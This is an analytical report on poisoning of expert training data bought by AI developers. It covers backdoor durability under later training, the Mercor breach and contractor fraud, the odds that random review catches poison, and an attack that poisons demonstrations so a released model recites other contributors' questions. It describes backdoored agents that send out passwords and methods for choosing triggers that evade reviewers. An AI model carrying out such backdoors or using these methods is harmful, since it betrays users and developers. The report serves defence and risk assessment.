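Later training is more likely to weaken a planted behaviour that concerns a popular topic. Later data will probably include honest answers about a well-known politician, and honest answers weakened the slant against Biden when Yan and colleagues mixed them with the poison. They didn't test honest answers added after the poisoning, but the loss formula suggests that these would push the model the same way. A behaviour planted in a common type of task, such as writing poems, should be even more likely to weaken, because almost any general training set includes examples of that task.

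Behaviour that appears without a trigger is the easiest to remove, since every clean example can contradict it. Two of Zhan and colleagues' attempts to strengthen their backdoor accidentally produced agents that tried to send the passwords in 87% and 99% of clean cases. Clean SFT removed this behaviour completely within one epoch, while the ordinary backdoor, which did not activate on clean inputs, kept a fifth of its strength after several epochs. The researchers caution that the gradients of both faulty versions also conflicted with clean data, so their test cannot show whether the behaviour was removed faster because of this conflict or because it appeared without a trigger. But the ordinary backdoor's gradient conflicted slightly more than that of the version that misfired in 99% of clean cases, so the conflict alone doesn't explain the difference.

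A backdoor triggered by a narrow professional subject could be as durable as one triggered by a rare phrase, yet be set off by questions that real users ask. If a developer buys its only demonstrations on a rare disease from one specialist, later SFT may never cover the disease again, and the people who compare answers in preference training may not know enough about it to notice a slant. Reinforcement learning on maths and programming would change the planted behaviour only as a side effect.

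Flawed code is a different case because reinforcement learning regularly includes programming tasks. If scoring depends only on functional tests, a program with a planted vulnerability gets the same score as a secure one, so training does not discourage the flaw. It could even reinforce the flaw if the insecure version is simpler to write and passes more often. Adding security tests to the scoring would make training favour secure code, provided that some training tasks lead the model to produce the flaw.

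## How exposed are real purchases of expert data?

In a real purchase, an attacker has to get poisoned demonstrations into the supplier's delivery and past any checks by the supplier and the buyer. Hackers broke into at least one large supplier in 2026, and former employees say that people using stolen identities had been working there. Nobody has publicly alleged that the hackers or those workers planted a behaviour in a model.

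### A few sellers with the same customers

Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These figures come from a financial document described in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the main customers. About two thirds of the revenue goes to contractors. Investors valued the company at $20 billion in November, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026).

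Mercor's rivals include Scale AI, Surge AI, Handshake and micro1. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by Inc. Russia, annual revenue before contractors' pay is $2 billion at Mercor, more than $1 billion at Handshake and $500 million at micro1, up from $100 million eight months earlier. Scale's Outlier platform has more than 900,000 freelancers, according to a privacy group's complaint described in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*. Scale denies the complaint's charge of illegal monitoring and says it uses standard tools to verify identities and prevent fraud.

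Because competing developers buy from the same few firms, an intruder at one supplier could reach several models. Making data to one client's specification limits this risk, but micro1 also sells some ready-made data to more than one customer. A contractor who poisoned such a set would not need to know who the client was. More buyers also means more people checking the data, but this helps only if a buyer who finds a fault tells the supplier and the supplier tells the other buyers.

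Buyers increasingly want data on difficult professional work, such as legal reasoning, medical analysis and complex code, where they are least able to check the answers.

### Records of real workplaces

Suppliers have also begun to buy records that nobody wrote for training. Mercor is seeking startups that have closed or been taken over and offers up to several hundred thousand dollars for their code, Slack messages, emails, shared documents and recorded Zoom meetings, according to Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026). According to Inc. Russia, relaying Business Insider, micro1 plans to spend $1 billion in a year on such records and pays between $100,000 and $2 million for a medium-sized company's records. It usually tries to license everything a company has, so that a model can learn to reproduce an employee's work. VanHack, a recruitment company, handed over its Google files,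 internal wiki, Slack messages and customer database.

A developer could use these records as demonstrations by training a model to write the reply in an email thread, or the document that followed a meeting. For coding tasks, ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains that suppliers buy private code collections because they contain both the bugs and the engineers' corrections. Some of the material is used to build a simulated office in which a model practises. In that case, the supplier sells a setting and a way of scoring the model rather than answers to copy.

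Old records are hard to use for a planned attack, because an employee who wrote a Slack message three years ago had no reason to expect that it would train a model. Someone at the selling company could still edit the files before handing them over, and if the company has closed, there may be nobody left to notice the changes.

Accidental faults are more likely. A company's files contain outdated procedures and insecure code, and years of email will include some messages that outsiders wrote to deceive the reader. Reviewers have no specification to check these records against, and terabytes are far too much to read. One advantage over contractors' work is that most messages carry an author and a date. Micro1's chief revenue officer tells prospective sellers that such traceability matters for training.

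### The breach at Mercor

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to language models from many companies. Programmers download LiteLLM millions of times a day. According to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's developers found signs that someone had taken over a user's account on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and used it to distribute the code. The code searched victims' computers for database passwords and cloud service keys and sent out what it found, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. It was found and removed within hours.

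On 30 March, the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of Mercor's data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a service that tracks cyberattacks, lists 939 gigabytes of source code among the data the gang claimed to have. The Record mentions a total of only hundreds of gigabytes, so the true size is uncertain. The gang published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

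Mercor soon confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said that it had moved promptly to contain the incident and that outside investigators were at work (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It did not answer Nolan's questions about Lapsus$'s claims, and it was not clear how the gang had obtained the data.

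Meta then suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that by 23 April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits over contractors' personal data, including recorded job interviews and facial scans. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. Meta had still not returned in late July, but Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026) still counted OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among Mercor's customers that month.

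All these accounts describe theft, and none alleges that anyone altered training data. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that customers' datasets "may have been compromised", but she is writing about exposed data. The OECD's incident entry, *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), also describes only exposure.

The breach still matters for poisoning because passwords and cloud keys often let their holder change files as well as read them. An intruder with that access could edit demonstrations after the supplier's reviewers had approved them. An extortion gang has little reason to do so, since it makes money by announcing what it has stolen, but someone who wanted to influence a model would keep the intrusion secret.

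Stolen files could also help a later attacker. A contractor like Katya never learns who the client is, but project guidelines and Slack messages might name the client and show which subjects it is buying data on. It is unclear how much of this leaked. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* gives a reported asking price of $1 million for a non-exclusive copy of the data, less than the $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day.

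### Workers with stolen identities

An attacker can also get hired as a contractor. In Forbes' *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi*, five former employees said people at Mercor had suspected since November 2024 that some contractors were North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get past its checks. Some of them allegedly worked on projects for American developers, including Anthropic. Mercor dismissed one early suspect, a trusted project leader, after its fraud-detection systems confirmed the suspicion.

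Another former employee said a candidate's video interview showed what looked like an office full of people in identical headsets. A second candidate's video showed the same room from a different angle. Mercor has since set up an anti-fraud team and uses an outside company to verify identities. It claims to have the leading detection systems in its industry.

Nobody in these accounts alleges poisoning. The suspected operatives were reportedly among the best at programming tasks, worked up to 80 hours a week and delivered excellent code, as one would expect from people who wanted to keep getting paid. But a supplier that looks for careless work would have no reason to suspect them, and a contractor with a different aim could build the same reputation before slipping in anything harmful. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa*, a Czech account of the same investigation, adds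 that the work gave the suspected operatives access to information about what training data the developers were collecting.

The other fraud that Forbes describes involved the manager responsible for Anthropic's account. Several former employees say that he hired his brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The scheme was discovered when someone noticed that contractors on certain projects had received more than Mercor had billed Anthropic. Mercor says that it recovered the money and that no client lost any. This fraud showed up in the accounts, but a manager who placed a relative on a project to write slanted answers at the normal rate would leave no trace there.

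### The dispute over Chinese customers

In late 2026, Mercor's competitors criticized it over where its data goes. ChinaTalk identified at least nine American companies that help Chinese developers, and named Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing among those selling them about $500 million worth of data. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a similar estimate from Forbes of what China's six largest AI developers spend each year on American data-labelling firms. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia, partly to win more Chinese customers.

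The founders of micro1 and Scale AI criticised these sales, and Mercor was accused of helping Chinese companies copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company had Chinese customers but denied helping anyone copy those models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. He said these customers accounted for less than 1% of revenue. If revenue is $2 billion a year, that would be less than $20 million, so if both figures are right, other suppliers account for nearly all of the half billion. Micro1's founder, who says his own company does not sell to Chinese developers, has a commercial interest in the argument.

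Neither side alleges tampering. The dispute is relevant to poisoning mainly because it shows how widely one supplier's work can be distributed. A poisoned dataset sold in both countries would affect developers who don't share security information with each other, and a government that found the poisoning first might prefer not to disclose it.

### No confirmed case

There is no publicly confirmed case of a data supplier delivering deliberately poisoned demonstrations. The known incidents at Mercor involved people who wanted money or secrets.

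This absence is only weak evidence that such poisoning has not happened. A well-made backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses its trigger, and a slanted answer about a tax rule looks like an ordinary mistake. A developer who found either would have trouble proving intent, particularly if the supplier had merged its contractors' work and thrown away the record of who wrote what. The developer would also have commercial reasons not to disclose it.

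Poisoning may not be worth the trouble for most people in a position to try it. A contractor usually doesn't know which model the work will train, can't test the result before delivery, and may never find out whether the developer used it. Billing for hours not worked is simpler and pays sooner. An attacker with political aims or a government's backing might be more patient. The likelihood of such attacks is hard to judge because there is little research on attacks through contractors, a shortage Souly and colleagues pointed out in 2025, and the incidents of 2026 don't resolve the question.

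### What a random check would find

Most buyers can afford to have experts read only part of a delivery. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a buyer receives 10,000 demonstrations and has 200 of them reviewed, chosen at random. If N is the number delivered, k the number poisoned, m the number reviewed and r the chance that a reviewer recognises a poisoned demonstration on reading it, then approximately:

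chance of recognising none = (1 − r × k / N)^m

With 50 poisoned demonstrations and reviewers who recognise every one, this is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. (The exact figure is slightly lower, at 36%, because the buyer would not review the same demonstration twice.)

| Poisoned, out of 10,000 | None recognised if reviewers recognise all they read | None recognised if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
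| 10 | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 37% | 90% |
| 250 | 0.6% | 61% |

If a delivery contains 250 poisoned demonstrations, a sample of 200 will almost certainly include at least one of them, and will include five on average. But if nine out of ten reviewers would accept each poisoned demonstration, the buyer will still approve the delivery more often than not.

A larger sample helps but takes more expert time. To have a 95% chance of recognising at least one of 50 poisoned demonstrations, the buyer would have to review about 600 demonstrations if reviewers recognised every poisoned one they read, and about 6,000 if they recognised one in ten. At half an hour each, reviewing 6,000 would take 3,000 hours. If only ten were poisoned, which was enough in some of the experiments, reviewers who recognised one in ten would have a 35% chance of missing them all even if they read all 10,000.

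The formula also treats every reading as independent. This suits errors that are visible in a single answer, such as a wrong drug dose, better than a slant that shows only across many answers by the same person. A random sample includes too few of any one person's answers for reviewers to notice the pattern.

Suppose instead that 100 contractors each wrote 100 demonstrations, and one of them wrote all 50 poisoned ones. If the buyer reviews two demonstrations from each contractor, the chance that none of the 200 is poisoned is 25%, compared with 37% if all 200 are chosen at random. But if reviewers recognise only one in ten of the poisoned demonstrations they read, the chance of missing the poison is about 90% with either method. The buyer could use the same 200 reviews to read everything that two contractors wrote. This would make the pattern far easier to see, but two contractors chosen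 at random would include the one who wrote the poison only 2% of the time. Cheap automatic comparisons could improve those odds by showing whose answers favour a product or recommend a scan unusually often.

Recognising one poisoned demonstration doesn't make the delivery safe. If there are 50 and the buyer corrects only that one, 49 remain. Honest deliveries also contain errors, perhaps half a dozen in a sample of 200, so a reviewer may well assume the poisoned answer was a careless mistake. The discovery is useful only if it leads the buyer to examine everything else by the same contractor or on the same subject. Checking by contractor requires the supplier to have recorded who wrote each demonstration.

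### What mixing does and does not change

If the developer mixes the 10,000 demonstrations into a million others, the poison share falls from 0.5% to about 0.005%, but the model still trains on all 50 poisoned ones. The extra data helps mainly where it contradicts the planted behaviour, as in the experiments with growing training sets, although none of those used an SFT set that large.

Leaving out part of the delivery reduces exposure more directly. If the developer picks 1,000 of the 10,000 demonstrations at random, about five of the 50 poisoned ones remain. Repetition increases exposure. If the developer trains on all of its expensive expert data four times and its general data once, the 50 poisoned demonstrations produce 200 exposures.

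Mixing also makes the poison harder to find. A random sample of 200 from the combined million would contain no poisoned demonstrations 99% of the time, so any review should come before the mixing. The developer should also label each demonstration with its supplier. It would need those labels to retrain the model without a suspect delivery, or to compare versions trained with and without it.

### Demonstrations that make a model leak

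A contributor can also poison data to steal other contributors' work. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) studied an attacker who contributes a few demonstrations, waits for the developer to release the model, and then tries to make it recite other contributors' questions. The attacker knows the general subject of the training set but not which base model the developer uses, and sees only the text the released model produces.

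The poisoned demonstrations look harmless. The attacker submits an ordinary question with its answer, then a second demonstration in which the prompt asks for a question on that topic and the response is the same question. From enough of these pairs, the model learns to answer requests for a question by reproducing one from its training data, including questions other people wrote. After the model is released, the attacker asks it for questions on several hundred topics, many times each. A separate model helps the attacker choose which topics to continue with, by identifying those that produce questions to which it assigns a low probability. Such questions are more likely to come from the training data than common ones, which any model could invent.

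Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned four open models on about 5,000 examples from public sets of mathematics and programming problems, which stood in for a company's private data. They counted a question as extracted if the model reproduced it almost word for word.

| Model and data | No poison | 50 poisoned demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights, mathematics | 2.38% | 8.84% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights, mathematics and code | 1.90% | 5.85% |

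Over 90% of the questions were not extracted in either case. But if the rise for the Qwen model applied to the whole set of 5,000, over 300 more questions would be extracted. Expert questions can take hours to write, and someone who extracts one can get an answer by asking the same model.

Filters did poorly against this poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means flagging every poisoned demonstration and nothing else. Furukawa and Oprea conclude that it missed most of the poison, but the score alone doesn't establish that, because a filter can also score badly by flagging too much clean data. Either fault would make the filter hard to use.

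The risk in an ordinary purchase is probably smaller. In their main experiments, Furukawa and Oprea trained the models to predict prompts as well as responses, and the questions they wanted to steal were prompts. Developers who calculate the loss only on responses, as in the SFT formula, don't train the model to write those questions. Furukawa and Oprea treat that case as a secondary test. They also studied data that members of the public submit freely. A contractor who answers assigned tasks could not add a request for a question unless the project allowed it, but many projects pay contractors to write their own prompts.

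This attacker does not need to break in, as the thieves at Mercor did. A developer can test for the leak by prompting its own model to write questions on each subject it has bought data on, and comparing them with the training set.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats poisoned training data as a supply-chain risk in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It says attackers might target instruction tuning as well as pretraining. One of the simpler protections it describes is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher of a dataset provides the code, and the user checks that the downloaded copy produces the same one.

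*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American security agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers bought data more directly. It warns organisations not to assume that data from other parties is accurate or free of malicious material. It advises them to record where data comes from, use hashes and digital signatures to detect changes, and consider asking suppliers to certify that a dataset contains nothing known to be compromised.

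These measures work better against an intruder than against a dishonest contractor. If Mercor's reviewers had signed each demonstration when they approved it, and the signing keys had stayed safe, a customer could have checked after the breach whether anyone had changed the files since. But a contractor's poison would already be in the file when the reviewer signed it, so the signature would be valid. A certificate is no better against a contractor, because it covers only the faults that the supplier knows about. Records of origin are the most useful of these measures in that case, provided they identify the individual writer and not just the supplier.

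Developers disclose little about how they handle the risk of poisoned demonstrations. For example, an outsider can't tell from OpenAI's public summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra how many bought demonstrations anyone read before training, or whether OpenAI could still trace one to its writer.
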